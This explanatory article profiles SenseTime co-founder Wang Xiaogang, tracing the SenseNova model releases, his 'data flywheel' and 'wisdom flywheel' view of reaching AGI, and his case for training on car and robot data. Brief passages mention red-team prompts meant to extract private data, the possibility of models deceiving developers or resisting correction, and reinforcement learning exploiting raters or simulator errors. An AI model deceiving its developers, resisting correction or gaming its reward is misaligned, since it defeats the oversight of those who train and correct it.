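# Wang Xiaogang on SenseNova large models and SenseTime's path to general AI

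## Who Wang Xiaogang is and what SenseNova is

Wang Xiaogang (王晓刚) is a computer scientist and a co-founder of SenseTime, the Chinese AI company that makes the SenseNova (日日新, "new every day") family of models. In 2023 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual task, to come from large models that take in text, images and other data together and then improve through feedback. By 2025 he thought AI developers had nearly used up the data on the internet and that new data would have to come from cars and robots.

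### From computer vision to SenseTime

Wang's field is computer vision, the branch of AI that gets information from pictures and video. According to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance*, he earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China in 2001, a master's at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2003 and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009, then returned to Hong Kong to teach. He did his early research in Hong Kong under Tang Xiao'ou, who had founded CUHK's Multimedia Laboratory in 2001. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* reports over 96,000 citations of Wang's work.

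Tang, Wang, Xu Li (now chief executive) and several colleagues from the same university founded SenseTime in October 2014. The company became known for face recognition, which it sold to customers including police departments and app makers. Wang became head of research in 2016, according to One Giant Leap's speaker biography *Wang Xiaogang*, and also ran the car business, SenseAuto. In late 2025 he became chairman of ACE Robotics, a robot company. Tang died on 15 December 2023, according to SenseTime's *Obituary* (2023). Chan and Cheng (2023) reported for Bloomberg that SenseTime's share price then had its worst fall in more than a year.

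In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime on its Entity List over the use of the company's face recognition against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The listing restricts exports of American technology to SenseTime, which limits its access to advanced chips. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company. SenseTime denies the allegations behind both measures.

SenseNova arrived when SenseTime's older business was shrinking. Revenue fell from RMB4.7 billion in 2021 to RMB3.4 billion in 2023, the year of the first SenseNova models, and recovered to RMB5.0 billion in 2025. SenseTime made a loss in each of those years. By the first half of 2025, generative AI, a segment that includes renting out computing power as well as models, brought in 77% of revenue, according to SenseTime's *Interim Report 2025* (2025). Computer vision had dropped to 18.5%. The remaining 4.5%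 came from a group of ventures that raise their own money, including SenseAuto, so the cars Wang was counting on for data brought in very little. That 4.5% excludes software for car cabins, which SenseTime had moved into computer vision.

Wang also has a large personal stake in SenseTime, so his forecasts of where AI is going bear on the value of his own shares. At the end of 2025, only he and Xu Li held shares with ten votes each, and Wang held about 5.7% of the votes. In September 2025, the company granted him rights to 200 million more shares, on condition that it meets performance targets.

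### Which of them was chief scientist

Some reports from July and August 2025 give the title of chief scientist to Wang, and others give it to Lin Dahua, another co-founder. For example, a report on the 2025 half-year results carried by NetEase calls Lin "Executive VP and Chief Scientist". The two are easy to confuse because Lin took his degrees at the same three universities as Wang, in the same order, and also teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

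Company documents give the two men different titles. The governance page that gives Wang's degrees lists him as "Chief Scientist" and Lin as "Chief Scientist for AI Infrastructure and Large Model", which reporters seem to have shortened. The page shows the board as it stood between 15 March and 30 May 2025, since it omits both a director who resigned on the first date and one who joined on the second. A June 2025 SenseTime circular to shareholders also lists Wang as chief scientist, the interim report notes no change in either man's details for the first half of the year, and the annual report published in April 2026 still gives Wang the title.

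Lin eventually succeeded Wang as chief scientist. A newer version of SenseTime's *Corporate Governance*, from the second half of 2026, lists Lin in that role and Wang as chief technology officer, and both as executive vice presidents. Wang was therefore chief scientist when SenseNova came out in April 2023 and stayed in the role for at least three years.

Lin's longer title also meant that he was in charge of the large models, at least by 2025, while Wang had the broader job of supervising the research team. So when Wang commented on SenseNova in 2025, he was speaking as Lin's senior colleague.

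### Who speaks for what

Xu Li speaks for the company on strategy and nearly always presents its new models. The April 2023 announcement of SenseNova included statements from both Xu Li and Wang (SenseTime, 2023). Xu Li is the only SenseTime executive with a statement in the later announcements of the July upgrade (SenseTime, 2023), version 5.0 (SenseTime, 2024) and version 6.5 (SenseTime, 2025).

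Lin speaks on multimodal research, which covers models that work with several kinds of data. SenseTime's site covered one of his keynotes, titled "Merging Language and Spatial Intelligence". Xu Bing, the youngest of the well-known founders and a former doctoral student in Tang's laboratory, handled fundraising and investments. He left the board in June 2025, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported that he would keep the investment arm and lead a separate chip subsidiary, so he tends to be the one who speaks about chips. That leaves Wang to speak about the general direction of research, cars and robots.

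### How a foundation model learns

SenseNova is a family of foundation models, which are neural networks trained on very large and varied data and then adapted to many tasks. Chinese sources usually call them "large models" (大模型).

The network's parameters are numbers that determine its output for any given input, and training adjusts them. Between April and July 2023, SenseTime's image generator, SenseMirage, grew from 1 billion parameters to 7 billion. Its language model at the time, SenseChat, had hundreds of billions. If each parameter takes two bytes of memory, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. A 200-billion-parameter model needs 400 gigabytes, which in 2023 had to be spread over several data-centre chips. Training takes far more memory, because the computer must also store the adjustments it is working out.

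A language model learns from tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next.
2. The training program looks up the token that really came next and computes the error, usually as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If *p* was 0.5 the error is about 0.7. If *p* was 0.01 it is about 4.6.
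3. The program works out, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction.

Then it repeats this many times with more text. Nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the right answer, which made the internet a convenient source. SenseTime put the training data of SenseNova 5.0 at "over 10TB" of tokens. TB normally means terabytes, a unit of storage, so the company probably meant over ten trillion tokens.

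The resulting model is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what a user asks, so developers add a second stage of training. They first train the model on examples of good answers. Often they then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers, people or a program score them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The feedback in Wang's 2023 view is part of this second stage.

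Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as parameters, data and computation all grow, a pattern known as the scaling law. Xu Li said in April 2024 that the scaling law still guided SenseTime's work. Running out of data would matter so much because the pattern depends on all three growing, and there is only so much good text on the internet. SenseTime had already trained SenseNova 5.0 on a large amount of synthetic data, meaning data generated by a computer instead of a person.

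A multimodal model handles text and other kinds of data. A common way to handle images is to cut each one into small patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the network uses for text tokens, so that one network can process words and patches together. In many models, a separate network (the encoder) processes images and is later joined to a language model that does most of the reasoning. SenseTime calls designs "native" when they combine the two from an early stage.

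This point matters for Wang's later argument because a multimodal model can train on the video that a car's cameras record, which is of little use to a text-only model.

### The SenseNova releases

At its launch, SenseNova was a brand covering several models. SenseChat wrote text, SenseMirage made pictures, and SenseAvatar turned a five-minute video of a person into a talking digital double. SenseSpace built 3D scenes, and SenseThings built 3D objects. The main releases since then have increasingly combined these abilities in shared models.

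| Date | Release | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | First SenseNova models | Separate models for text, images, digital people and 3D scenes |
| July 2023 | SenseChat 2.0, SenseMirage 3.0 | Language model in several sizes, including small ones for phones |
| April 2024 | SenseNova 5.0 | "Mixture of experts" design; room for about 200,000 tokens at once |
| July 2024 | SenseNova 5.5 | Live conversation using voice and camera |
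| April 2025 | SenseNova V6 | Language and vision in a single model |
| July 2025 | SenseNova V6.5 | Reasoning steps that mix text with images |
| November 2025 | SenseNova-SI | Open model for spatial tasks |
| January 2026 | SenseNova-MARS | Open model that combines visual reasoning with search |
| July 2026 | SenseNova-Vision | One open model for many standard vision tasks |
| July 2026 | SenseNova U1 Pro | Understanding, generation and action in one architecture |
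| November 2026 | SenseNova 6.8 Flash | Agent for office and design work |

Version 5.0 uses a mixture of experts, a design that divides parts of the network into many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then have a great many parameters without using all of them for every token. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at one time, is 200,000 tokens, about the length of a fairly long book in English.

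V6 marks the clearest break in the series. SenseTime describes it as China's first general-purpose model to combine language and vision natively, and it could analyse videos of up to ten minutes. V6.5 followed in July 2025. It used a smaller image encoder, with 1 billion parameters, and combined images with text earlier in processing. In December SenseTime announced NEO, an architecture meant to replace the usual separate encoder attached to a language model. In its annual report, SenseTime promised a model built on second-generation NEO for the second quarter of 2026 that would both understand and generate images.

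U1 Pro fits that description, though it appeared at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July. Yangcheng Evening News' *AI moves beyond chatbots into real-world applications at WAIC* (2026) describes a single system that handles visual perception, produces images at up to 8K resolution, and carries out tasks. The newspaper also calls it the industry's first foundation model designed for agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. That seems to be the company's own claim, and many earlier models from other developers were also designed for agents.

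SenseNova-Vision came out in the same month and is closer to SenseTime's early work. It finds objects, reads printed text, estimates depth and reconstructs 3D scenes, tasks that each used to need a specialist model. TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources SenseNova-Vision unified vision model* (2026) reports that the company released 50 million training samples with it and plans to build the model into the U series.

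The latest release, 6.8 Flash, makes animated presentations, posters and websites, and can work in 3D programs such as Blender. SenseTime also advertises a long-term memory that keeps track of a project across conversations. The evidence for the memory is weaker than for the other features. TechNode's *SenseTime launches SenseNova 6.8 Flash for office and design workflows* (2026) notes that the Chinese outlet QbitAI tested it on an internal development version, not the one customers get.

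Wang had cars and robots in mind, which are quite different from posters and presentations. SenseNova does have a robot branch, developed with partner companies. In December 2025, SenseTime and these partners released Kairos-SenseNova, a world model for robots (it predicts how a scene will change).

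## A multimodal model improved by feedback

Wang gave his account of the road to AGI in two sentences at the SenseNova launch on 10 April 2023. Developers, he said, now start from a powerful base model, use reinforcement learning and human feedback to "unlock" new abilities in it, and can then solve open-ended tasks more efficiently. He expected a "data flywheel" to give way to a "wisdom flywheel", with people and machines ending up in a kind of symbiosis. The wording differs between SenseTime's English release and SenseTime's Chinese release (2023):

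| English release | Chinese release, translated literally |
|---|---|
| "powerful foundation models" | one powerful multimodal base model (多模態基模型) |
| "unlocking new capabilities" | continually unlocking new abilities of the base model |
| "efficiently solving open-ended tasks" | more efficiently solving huge numbers of open-ended tasks |
| "wisdom flywheel" | wisdom or intelligence flywheel (智慧飛輪) |
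| "human-machine symbiosis" | shared human-machine intelligence (人機共智) |

Most of these differences are minor, but the loss of "multimodal" changes the claim.

### Why "multimodal" matters

OpenAI built ChatGPT, released in November 2022, by training a large model on text and then improving it using people's ratings of its answers. Wang was saying that the same method should work for a multimodal model, which also takes in pictures, and that this is the way to AGI.

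Two months after the launch, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* that chat systems had become a promising route to AGI in language but that the route in vision was still unclear. Others were moving in the same direction as Wang, though. In a Chinese review of the field, Chen, Zhang and Yu (2023) described a general shift from text-only models towards models that also handle speech and images.

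People rating a multimodal model can correct how it interprets a picture as well as what it writes, for example when it mistakes a child at the side of the road for a bin. This approach suited SenseTime, which had spent years on computer vision and much less time on language.

The Chinese text also refers to one base model where the English refers to several. SenseNova launched as a collection of separate models, so Wang was describing where research should go, not what the company was selling that day. He also used "AGI" loosely, saying that it "has given rise to" this way of working. Nobody had built AGI, so he must have meant the field or the goal. He gave no test for AGI and no date for reaching it.

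"Open-ended tasks" are those in which the system has to deal with whatever the user asks. At the launch, SenseTime said its driving software could recognise 3,000 types of object, but the software cannot use that list to answer a question such as "Is anyone about to cross?" The efficiency comes from reusing the base model. SenseTime's white paper on the ethics of large models, first published in July 2023, compares the older way of working to a craft workshop, where developers built a new model for every narrow use. With a base model, they do most of the training once and then adapt the result.

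### The two flywheels

Wang did not define either flywheel in his statement. A year later he appeared on stage at the SenseNova 5.0 event with Wang Gang, who ran Xiaomi's voice assistant, but SenseTime's Chinese release quotes only Wang Gang from their conversation. "Data flywheel" is a common industry term for a loop in which people use a product, their use produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users.

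What follows is a reconstruction of what Wang probably meant, using a driver-assistance system as the example. The data flywheel would go like this:

1. Cars record what their cameras see, and engineers pick out cases the system got wrong, such as a mattress lying in the lane.
2. Workers draw a box around the mattress in each image and label it.
3. Engineers retrain the system on the new labels and send the update to the cars.
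4. The better system helps to sell more cars, which record more footage.

Labelling is the slow part. At the launch, SenseTime was already selling a service that labels data automatically, which it claimed was nearly a hundred times as efficient as labelling by hand. Choosing the footage is also a problem. In an interview with Zhang (2025), *Cars Will Fuel AI's Leap to Robots Once Internet Data 'Drained Dry'*, Wang said that perhaps only 1% of the data from human driving is useful for training, and that picking it out is highly subjective.

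In the wisdom flywheel, people judge the model's answers instead of labelling the world for it:

1. Engineers show a multimodal model a clip of a ball rolling into the road and ask what the car should do.
2. The model gives several answers. One is to slow down, because a child may follow the ball. Another is to drive on, because the ball is small.
3. People choose the better answer. Engineers use many such choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. It predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that comes to about 73%.
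4. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model on these scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
5. The improved model gets harder clips, and people judge its answers again.

Only the names of the flywheels, their order, and the use of reinforcement learning and human feedback come from Wang, not the ball or the car. The formula is the standard one for this kind of training. At the launch, Wang also said that the variety of SenseTime's settings, the complexity of the tasks and the richness of the data showed what its models could do, which is consistent with a loop that depends on customers using the models.

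The second loop has an advantage over the first, since people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. But it still depends on their judgement. If the model's knowledge exceeds that of its raters, they may reward answers that merely sound right. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, said in Shanghai in September 2025 that AI was starting to reach the limits of human data, and that he counted fine-tuning by human experts as part of the era that relies on such data. On his view, the wisdom flywheel would mostly pass on what people already know.

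Wang spoke of reinforcement learning *and* human feedback, so some of the scores could come from sources other than people, such as a simulated road or a program that checks proofs. By 2025 his car business was using simulation in this way, and Zhang compared it to how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to get round a shortage of language data.

### How SenseTime built multimodal models

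Less than four weeks before Wang spoke, SenseTime had released INTERN 2.5, a multimodal model it developed with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities. SenseTime (2023) said the model had 3 billion parameters and could describe images, answer questions about them and find a picture to match a description. It could also generate traffic scenes, such as dogs running on the road, to help driving systems handle rare cases. According to China Daily's *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom* (2023), users set the model tasks in words, which is close to what Wang meant by "open-ended".

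Its headline result was a score above 65 mAP on COCO, a standard test of object detection. SenseTime said no other model had managed this. COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes in which people have marked 80 kinds of object, and the model has to draw a box around each object and name it. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, passes a threshold. Average precision combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of the real objects it found. mAP (mean average precision) averages this figure over all 80 kinds of object and ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. Some of the lost points come from boxes that were in the right place but slightly too big or too small, so a score of 65 does not mean that the model missed 35% of the objects.

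COCO is also a closed task, limited to the same 80 kinds of object. Although the score is good evidence that INTERN 2.5 had strong vision, it is weak evidence that the model could handle whatever a user asked. The model was also far smaller than SenseChat. SenseTime had started work on large vision models in 2019 and later applied its methods to language, but it kept developing the two kinds of model separately.

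They came together in SenseNova 6.0, according to SenseTime's summary of an essay by Lin Dahua. China Daily's *SenseTime unveils large model SenseNova V6* (2025) reported that SenseTime released this version, also called V6, on 10 April 2025. Wang had made his statement exactly two years earlier. SenseTime said the model had over 600 billion parameters.

One of the two main ways to build such a model is adaptation training, in which developers add vision to a finished language model. A small connecting network usually converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can process like words. This takes fairly little training, since the language model is already trained. The drawback, according to Lin, is that the model often fails to learn deeper connections between language and vision, because its parameters took shape before it processed any images.

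In native training, the model learns from text and images together during the main stage of training, so the same parameters adjust to both. This costs more and can go wrong. When SenseTime launched a combined model shortly before V6, it acknowledged that many attempts across the industry had made models worse at reasoning and following instructions, which it blamed on poor data and training methods.

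SenseTime responded by changing the training data. It used large numbers of documents in which text and pictures naturally alternate, and generated more examples artificially with methods including inverse rendering, which works backwards from a picture to the shapes, materials and lighting that could have produced it. It then trained the model on tasks from its own business that need both text and images: analysing documents, following video, and interpreting what happens in streets and in cars. SenseTime described the result as a closed loop in which practical use improves the base model. This was the closest the company came to describing Wang's flywheel in operation, though it did not use his term.

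The combined model tied for first place in China with DeepSeek V3, a text-only model, in SuperCLUE's 2024 test of Chinese language models, so native training need not ruin a model's language skills. The result does not show that native training is better than adaptation. To test that, SenseTime would have to train the same model both ways and compare the results. Others in China have taken the same approach. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence argues that predicting the next token can work for images, video and robot actions as well as for language.

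Wang has sided with Lin, at least on robots. He told the Chinese outlet Phoenix in August 2026 that many robot systems just attach a control module to an open-source video generator, and lose a lot of efficiency and performance because nobody designed the parts to work together.

SenseNova V6.5 went further by including images in its reasoning. Most multimodal models accept an image and then reason about it in words. That is awkward for a geometry problem, where a person would probably draw an extra line on the diagram. V6.5 can produce an image as one of its steps and reason from it. SenseTime wrote a small set of examples, used them to teach the model the basic skill, and then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

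Here the developers had to teach the model the ability by example before reinforcement learning could strengthen it. Wang's claim that reinforcement learning "unlocks" abilities fits better where the base model can already do something occasionally and training makes it reliable. SenseTime also doesn't say who or what scored V6.5's answers, so its account is not evidence for the human half of Wang's formula.

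### Lin Dahua's case against language alone

Wang said that the base model should be multimodal but didn't explain why. Lin gave an argument for it in the 2025 essay *Toward Multimodal General Intelligence*. He argued that intelligence is fundamentally about interacting autonomously with the outside world, and that language only describes that world. To get from language models to general intelligence, AI must therefore also take in images, video, sound and spatial information. His commercial argument was that reports contain charts, doctors use scans, and cities and factories produce a lot of video.

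The commercial argument is hard to dispute. The argument about AGI depends heavily on its first premise, which is a definition. If intelligence means dealing with the physical world, a text-only model obviously lacks something. But a text-only model can write software, run it, read the error messages and try again, so it can interact autonomously with something outside itself without visual input. Someone who defines AGI as the ability to do most intellectual work could accept everything Lin says about language and still think text might be enough.

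The second premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. People describe the world at length, and a model may be able to learn a good deal about it from their descriptions. The linguist Yuan Yulin (2025) defends this view in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?"). He rejects the comparison of language models to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Yuan prefers Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of things. The shadows carry information about the things, and he thinks text does too.

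Yuan's examples are the words "table" and "hungry". Sentences about tables describe what people do with them, and sentences about hunger describe what causes it, how it feels and what people do about it. He argues that a model can build an approximate picture of the world from enough of these sentences, and that language models can therefore still lead to AGI.

How much this weakens Lin's argument depends on the word "approximate". Text is full of facts about tables, but people rarely write down things a robot needs to know, such as how hard to grip a particular cup or how far a wet plate will slide. A system that drafts contracts doesn't need this knowledge, so Lin's argument is much stronger for robots and cars, which are Wang's side of the business, than for AGI in general.

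Language may fall short for a different reason. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) agrees with Lin that language is not enough, but he wants to add probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of how people think. These are explicit, structured models of what causes what and how likely it is. If he is right, adding more video will not necessarily supply what is missing.

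### Feedback for ability and feedback for control

In his 2023 statement, Wang described human feedback only as a way to make a model more capable, and did not mention safety. Developers also use feedback to restrain models. If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for a poison, training makes refusals more likely. Liu Xuebo and colleagues (2023), in a Chinese review written a few months later, treated alignment with human preferences and the safety and control of models as two separate research topics. Wang's statement was two sentences at a product launch, so it would be unfair to conclude much from the omission, but it does show which use of feedback he had in mind.

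SenseTime discussed the other use in its white paper. The paper opens with a letter from Tian Feng, who headed the company's research institute on AI and industry, proposing "three-dimensional alignment". The first dimension is between people and machines. A system's goals should match its users' intentions, and its behavior should fit human values, social norms and the law. Tian wants developers to use human feedback to find and correct problems, during both testing and use. The second dimension is between people, who should agree on values across cultures. The third is between humanity, technology and the environment.

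Only the first dimension is about controlling an AI system. The other two are hopes for international agreement and green business, and a company could make progress on both without making its models safer.

SenseTime reports that it screened SenseNova's training data for errors, tampering and sensitive information. Testers gave SenseChat misleading prompts to see whether it would reveal private data or produce politically or ethically sensitive content, and they reworded questions to see whether its answers stayed consistent. The company says it then used the results in reinforcement learning to make the models more resistant to such prompts. It also used filters and human reviewers to check inputs and outputs, and hidden watermarks to make generated content traceable.

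So SenseTime was using feedback for control within three months of Wang's statement. It is harder to judge how well this worked, because the company, citing security, gave its test results only to selected recipients. It said that SenseNova handled risks rather well compared with the main models worldwide. The tests also covered a limited set of dangers, and none of those it describes for SenseChat checked whether the model would deceive its developers or resist correction. That was partly a choice, because the white paper urges policymakers to concentrate on risks that people have already observed. It discusses the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, but recommends a "dynamic balance" between development and governance instead.

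Nothing in the white paper indicates that Wang, then chief scientist, had a part in it. Tian and Hu Zhengkun, who led SenseTime's research on AI ethics, wrote it. The editorial board includes Xu Li and Zhang Shaoting, a deputy head of research, and the paper thanks more than twenty other people, but it doesn't list Wang in any of these roles.

He has talked about safety more since moving into robots. At WAIC in July 2026, he said that a digital model's mistakes only spoil some text or an image, while a robot's misjudgement causes real and irreversible loss, according to a report carried by Phoenix. The following month he said that homes demand very high safety and reliability because nobody controls the environment there. This is safety in an engineer's sense, where the robot should do its job without breaking anything or hurting anyone. In these remarks, Wang does not discuss the separate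 problem of whether people could still correct a system that had become more capable than they are.

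## New data from cars and robots

Wang made his fullest case for physical data in the July 2025 interview with Zhang, while he was still running SenseAuto. The argument has four parts:

1. The value of the internet's data is largely exhausted.
2. The next stage of AI needs new data, which has to come from interaction with the physical world.
3. Cars already produce such data, and there are tens of millions of them.
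4. AI will therefore move from phones to cars, and from cars to robots.

Wang had already grouped phones, cars and robots together in 2024, before he made the argument about data. In KrASIA's *SenseAuto's end-to-end AI model push*, he called them the only interfaces between people and computers. He considered cars the best place for multimodal AI because phones mostly offered text and robots weren't yet in mass production.

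### Whether the internet has run out

"Exhausted" could mean that developers have already collected most of the good data, that each further gain from it is smaller, or that models can learn nothing more from it. Wang has said something close to all three. In a December 2025 interview with KrASIA, he said that gains were slowing as online data became saturated. He went further at the T-EDGE conference that month, saying that once developers have mined the intelligence in text and images, "there is no more to extract", as zhangxinyue (2026) reported in *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI*.

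The two weaker claims are plausible, and Sutton's remarks about the limits of human data support them, though Wang gives no figures. The strongest claim is wrong, because a better training method can get more out of the same text and developers can generate new text, as SenseTime did for SenseNova 5.0.

Wang also places the claim in a history of AI. In version 1.0, people labelled images by hand, and their work limited how good a system could be. Version 2.0 learned from the internet, and 3.0 will learn from the physical world. He told Zhang that SenseTime's own path might reflect an inherent law of AI's development, though it is also the order in which the company entered its markets.

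### Progress without physical data

The main objection is that AI has advanced greatly since July 2025 in areas that need no physical data. In mathematics and software, a model can attempt a problem and a program can check the attempt, which produces new data for reinforcement learning.

"The Mathocalypse" (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes one of the most striking results, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI released it on 6 October 2026, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, so the model can't have found it ready-made on the internet. Wang's second step therefore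 fails as a claim about AI in general.

According to 42HOW, a Chinese car-technology outlet, SenseAuto presented its new driving system in early 2025 as a "DeepSeek moment". DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length from a small set of good examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Its new data came from its own attempts, not from cars or robots.

The best reply is that skill at checkable tasks, such as proofs, might not carry over to the physical world. A proof checker can reliably check millions of proofs using very little compute. A robot learning to carry wet plates has no such checker. It can practise on real plates, which is slow and breaks them, or in a simulator, which may get the friction wrong.

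Wang does not seem to have made this reply in public or discussed the mathematics results. He came closest at WAIC in July 2026, when he said that a robot's mistakes do more harm than a digital model's. Media OutReach Newswire's *ACE ROBOTICS Unveils Kairos 3.1 and Expands Its Embodied AI Stack* (2026) also reports this remark. It addresses how much harm mistakes do, but the reply also needs to address how hard they are to detect.

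It would also narrow his argument, because it makes the case for physical data for robots, not for AI in general. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and Wang had already been moving towards it. KrASIA reported in December 2025 that he expected the breakthrough to come from robots learning reusable skills, not from a leap towards AGI. At T-EDGE he said that *robots* would never understand the physical world by reading articles or looking at pictures.

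### How much useful data cars supply

Zhang's article says SenseAuto's products have been delivered in more than 3.6 million vehicles. However, Li Kangzi (2025), in *商汤绝影与东风汽车深化合作* ("SenseAuto and Dongfeng deepen their cooperation"), gives that figure for cabin software. For driving systems, SenseAuto was working with four carmakers on seven car models. Cabin software has little to do with the road, so the 3.6 million figure is a poor measure of how much road video SenseAuto could get.

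The "tens of millions" of cars must be the whole industry's, and SenseAuto needs carmakers' cooperation to use their data. In 2024 Wang said carmakers were willing to share it when SenseAuto had a specific problem to solve. He added that the scenes developers want become harder and more expensive to find as they collect more data.

Most of the footage is also of little use for training. Wang estimates that perhaps only 1% is worth keeping, so 10,000 hours of recording would yield 100 useful hours. Much of the rest is probably routine driving that the system can already handle. The selection is subjective, so a strict engineer might keep 0.5%, or 50 hours, and a lenient one 2%, or 200 hours.

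Another problem with calling this interaction is that a recording of a person driving shows only what happened after the choice that person made. A system learning by trial and error needs data on what would have happened otherwise, for example if the car had braked a second later.

### UniAD, from camera to planned path

SenseAuto's driving work builds on UniAD, a network that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Most driving systems then used separate models to find objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Each passed on its finished answer, so early mistakes could build up. UniAD does all these jobs in one network:

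1. An encoder combines the camera images into a map of the surroundings as seen from above.
2. One module finds and follows road users, while another marks lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. A motion module predicts several possible paths for each road user, including the car itself.
4. An occupancy module divides the ground into cells and predicts which cells will be occupied.
5. A planner combines all this with a command (left, right or straight on) and produces a path.

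The modules communicate through "queries", lists of numbers that each represent something like a car or a lane. A query can carry more information than a box drawn around an object. Because the modules are connected, training can also trace an error in the plan back to the ones that contributed to it.

When the system is running, a last step moves the planned path *τ̂* away from obstacles. It looks for the path *τ* that minimises

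λ₁‖*τ* − *τ̂*‖² + λ₂ Σ *D*(*τ*ₜ)

The first term penalises departures from the network's plan. *D* adds a penalty for each occupied cell near the car at time *t* that falls with distance along a bell curve. A cell two standard deviations away counts about 14% as much as one directly under the car. The two λs set the balance between following the plan and avoiding occupied cells.

Hu and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Over three seconds, its planned position was on average 1.03 metres from where the human driver went, and its collision rate was 0.31%. ST-P3, an earlier camera-based system, had an average distance of 2.11 metres and a collision rate of 0.71%.

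They also tested whether the intermediate jobs improved planning. Without them, the planned path had an error of 1.13 metres compared with the human's path, and a collision rate of 0.77%. With all of them, the error fell only slightly, to 1.00 metres, but the collision rate fell by 44%, to 0.43%.

These numbers don't show that UniAD can drive, because the test was open-loop, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out. The system proposed a path, but the recording continued unchanged, so the system's mistakes never affected what happened next.

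The Shanghai AI Laboratory did most of the work on UniAD. Several of the paper's sixteen authors came from Wuhan University and two from SenseTime's research arm, one of whom also belonged to the laboratory. Wang was not an author. The paper won the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference that received more than 9,000 submissions, according to CVPR (2023). SenseTime (2023) announced the award as recognition for "SenseTime and its joint labs", which is fairer than Zhang's statement that SenseTime unveiled UniAD. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 review, still calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

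### Kaiwu and R-UniAD

UniAD learns by imitating people, so it depends on good examples. Its predictions also cover only other road users, as *The Role of World Models in Shaping Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes. UniAD can't show what the cameras would record if the car did something else.

SenseAuto launched a world model, Kaiwu (开悟), for this purpose in November 2024. Wang told Zhang that a developer enters a vehicle's 3D trajectory and Kaiwu generates the matching video. For example, an engineer could choose a path that takes the car towards a lorry cutting in from the next lane, and get footage of a near-collision without endangering anyone.

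R-UniAD, which followed in early 2025, uses Kaiwu for reinforcement learning. Wang described three stages to 42HOW:

1. A large model in a data centre learns the basics by imitating a limited set of human drives.
2. The model practises inside Kaiwu. It chooses what to do, Kaiwu generates what happens next, a reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the model.
3. Engineers use the large model to train a smaller one that can run in a car, a process called distillation.

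Wang gave the example of a difficult traffic scene that drivers get through in only 10% of high-quality human driving data. The model can retry the scene until it succeeds, and he thought this could make the data for that scene ten to a hundred times as useful. If that held for all 100 useful hours in the invented example, they would be as useful as 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

SenseTime estimated that the method would cut overall data needs by a factor of ten, though this probably doesn't hold everywhere. Li Kangzi's report from the Shanghai motor show in April 2025 gives a factor of a hundred. Wang declined to give 42HOW an exact figure because the method needed more practical testing. At that point simulation supplied about 20% of SenseAuto's data, and he hoped to raise this to 50–80%.

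The more a company relies on simulation, the more the simulator's errors matter. For example, a car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a wet road, a car whose tyres allow a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the simulator assumes 8, the simulated car needs only 25 metres, and a model that learns to brake at the last safe moment in simulation will stop 15 metres too far along the real road. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it reinforces whatever behaviour scores best, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

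Wang said that Kaiwu's videos have to be accurate as well as good-looking, and that the simulator needs variety and a sound reward function. But world models are weakest at dangerous scenes. Yang, Chitta and colleagues report in *ReSim* that models trained only on expert driving struggle to represent hazardous behaviour because the data contain so little of it. A developer who uses a world model to make up for a lack of crash data may therefore find that it simulates crashes poorly.

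There is some evidence that the approach works anyway. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Huawei, reports 45.5% fewer collisions in an industrial simulator and about 200 km on real roads without a human takeover. The road result is encouraging, but the test was short enough that the true takeover rate could still be as high as one every 67 km or so, at the usual 95% confidence level. SenseAuto's rival Momenta put its own reinforcement-learning world model into mass production in April 2026, according to S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026).

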